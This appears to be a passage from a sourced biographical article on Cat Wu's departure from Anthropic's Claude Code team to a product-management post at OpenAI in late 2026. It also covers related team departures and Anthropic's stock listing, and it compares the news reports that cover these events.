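Natasha Mascarenhas of The Information also broke the news of the return, citing unnamed sources. swadu (2025), in *Sources*, reposted her headline and opening line on 16 July. Mascarenhas called the move "a surprising reversal" and said it came two weeks after the pair had left, which fits the date of the first report. Hayden Field wrote only that they were "reportedly" back in a short item for The Verge, copied on the site thevergetoday, so it is probably not independent confirmation. Nobody disputes the return, since both then worked publicly for Anthropic for more than a year.

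None of these accounts explains why they left or came back, and no public explanation from Wu is known. Regret or a better offer from Anthropic would fit the facts equally well.

### The farewell in autumn 2026

Wu's last working day at Anthropic was Friday 30 October 2026. She posted her farewell on X on Tuesday 3 November and announced her new job at OpenAI there the next day. The weekdays come from mako's *ניהלה את הכלי הכי חשוב בתעשייה ועורקת למתחרה* (2026), an Israeli news report. Many Asian reports date the posts a day later because China is 16 hours ahead of California in November. Now Finance, for example, dates the farewell to the 4th and the OpenAI announcement to the 5th. 王 mistakenly wrote on 5 November that Friday would be her last day, when that Friday had already passed.

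Most of what is known about Wu's farewell post comes from 凤凰网科技's *离职消息公布仅一天，Claude Code负责人宣布加盟OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's report on the move. Wu described how people's use of Claude Code had changed. At first they approved most of its actions by hand and mainly had it answer questions and write tests. By the time of the post, it was building new products and carrying out large code migrations, which move a program to a different language or system. She also recalled the reinforcement-learning environment that had first won her over, and thanked the team and its users.

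She gave no reason for leaving in the post. When someone asked whether she would now take a holiday, she replied "post agi!", meaning after artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task) arrives. 王 reads the joke as a hint of what came next. The two posts were only a day apart, so she had presumably accepted the new job before she said goodbye.

### What she said about joining OpenAI

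In her announcement, Wu said she had great respect for OpenAI. According to 快科技's *OpenAI挖走Claude Code核心操盘手！前产品负责人Cat Wu正式加盟* (2026), she credited the company with proving that scaling works, meaning that AI models keep improving as developers train larger ones with more data and computing power. She also praised it for bringing AI to more than a billion people and for treating good products as central to its mission. The number of people using OpenAI's products is the closest thing to a reason for choosing the company in either post.

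She wrote that she wanted to build agents that support people and their teams and leave them in control, so that they have more time for the people and work they love. She had said something similar about Anthropic's products in May. By control, she probably meant that users should set the task and the limits and be able to step in, rather than approve every action, since by July she was recommending auto mode. She did not explain this in the post.

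OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reposted the announcement and welcomed her. Her new manager, Thibault Sottiaux, did the same and added a joke, "CatGPT". Peter Steinberger, who created the agent OpenClaw, also congratulated her, although Wu had defended Anthropic's restrictions on using its subscriptions with OpenClaw earlier in the year.

### Her post at OpenAI

Wu is head of product management for Core Products. According to 凤凰网科技, an OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that she would report to Sottiaux and work with Nick Turley on products for businesses and with Ashley Alexander on products for consumers. According to mako, Anthropic declined to comment on her departure.

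This structure dates from a reorganisation in May 2026. The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*, which draws on Wired's coverage, reports that Brockman formally took over product strategy after filling in for Fidji Simo, an executive on medical leave. Turley, who had been head of ChatGPT, moved to enterprise products. Alexander, a former Instagram vice-president who had been running OpenAI's health products, took over consumer products.

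Sottiaux, previously the head of Codex, took over the middle team. According to The Key Executives, a site that covers senior appointments, the change merged ChatGPT, Codex and the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models, into a single core product team. Sottiaux was also working on a planned "super app" that would combine ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's web browser, Atlas.

*Claude Code灵魂人物，开始反思Vibe Coding的未来了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿, exaggerates Wu's job, probably because of the merger. It says she directly runs ChatGPT, Codex and the API. Those are the core team's products, but Sottiaux leads the team, and OpenAI confirmed only that Wu leads the team's product management. TMTPost, which describes the same merged team, says OpenAI had not disclosed which products she would be responsible for. Three weeks later, 云头条's *Claude Code 大牛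 Thariq 跳槽 OpenAI* (2026) still described her job as product management for the core team.

Leading product management for such a team could still give her great influence over what OpenAI builds. It is unclear how she shares decisions with Turley and Alexander. For example, OpenAI has not said whether Wu or Turley would decide on a change to ChatGPT that a large company wanted.

The core team's work overlaps a good deal with what Wu did at Anthropic. Codex, like Claude Code, began as a tool for programmers and then spread to other office workers. TMTPost reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June, about 20 per cent of whom were not developers. By 29 September, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had more than 35 million weekly users.

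OpenAI was also bringing its products closer together. It planned to combine the usage allowances for advanced features in ChatGPT and Codex from December and, according to emails some users received, to test merging its Chat and Work products on a small scale. Anthropic had merged chat and Cowork in September, while Wu was still there, so she arrived at OpenAI with recent experience of a very similar problem. That would make her a useful hire, but nobody at OpenAI has said this was why the company hired her.

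### Other departures from the Claude Code team

Wu was the third well-known member of the Claude Code team to leave in about a week. Anthony Morris, who created the desktop version, left on 23 October, according to TMTPost. Shihipar announced his departure the next day. EconoTimes' *Thariq Says He Left Anthropic After More Than a Year* (2026) reports that he planned a break before starting something new, praised the company's mission and said he trusted his colleagues to lead it. In his farewell, he recommended following several of them, including Wu, who announced her own departure ten days later.

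王 also includes Jenny Wen, who led design for Claude and Cowork, and so counts four departures since June. Cherny stayed at Anthropic, though he and Wu had left the company together in 2025. The two appeared together so often that TechCrunch mentioned the nickname "Batman and Robin" when it interviewed Wu in May 2026.

Several of those who left also went to OpenAI. Austin Lau, Anthropic's first growth marketer, announced on the same day as Wu that he was joining the Codex growth team. Shihipar followed on 25 November, or 26 November in Asian reports. 爱范儿 also includes Morris, but its source is someone who posts leaks online, and Morris had not confirmed the move when the article appeared.

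爱范儿 overstates the case when it concludes that OpenAI had acquired a ready-made Claude Code team. Even if Morris did join, the group would consist of a product manager, two engineers and a marketer, without the tool's creator. The article also says that Sottiaux recruited them one after another. He may have, but people who have worked well together often follow one another to a new employer without much persuasion.

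Shihipar explained his choice more fully than Wu did. 云头条 reports that he was proud of his time at Anthropic and expected both companies to matter in the future. He thought he could do the most to help bring AI to the world by working at OpenAI and, like Wu, mentioned its billion users. One critic replied online that someone who really believed in safe AI would not have switched, and that Shihipar had done it for the money. Shihipar answered that he believed in a "race to the top", in which competitors push one another to do better, and that nobody would benefit if a single company dominated. Wu may share this view, but she has not said so publicly.

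### The stock market listing

Wu left shortly before Anthropic went public. The company had published its prospectus in late October, and it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share. A lock-up usually prevents staff from selling their shares for some months after a listing. Former employees sometimes face different terms, which led to speculation that Wu had left to sell sooner.

Someone asked her about this on X. According to mako, she replied that she did not know whether leaving would let her sell her shares before colleagues who stayed, and that this had not been a consideration. Her reply is the only direct evidence on the point, and it is hard to check without knowing how many shares she held and under what conditions.

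Other commentators wondered why anyone would leave just before such a listing. TMTPost asks in a heading whether the leavers no longer wanted the money. They may not have given up much, because departing employees usually keep the shares they have already earned and lose only future ones, and a new employer may make up for that loss. 爱范儿 writes that OpenAI spent heavily to hire the group, but gives no figures.

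The same article reports the departures alongside a fall in Anthropic's share price, which closed at $81.91 on 24 November, below the offer price. It does not show that one caused the other. It also attributes the fall to a weaker market and says that Morgan Stanley, the bank responsible for steadying the price, had used up one of its means of doing so.

Wu's reply dealt only with the timing of share sales, so it does not rule out other financial motives. Her pay and equity at OpenAI are not public. According to TMTPost, it is also unknown whether OpenAI approached her or how long they had been talking.
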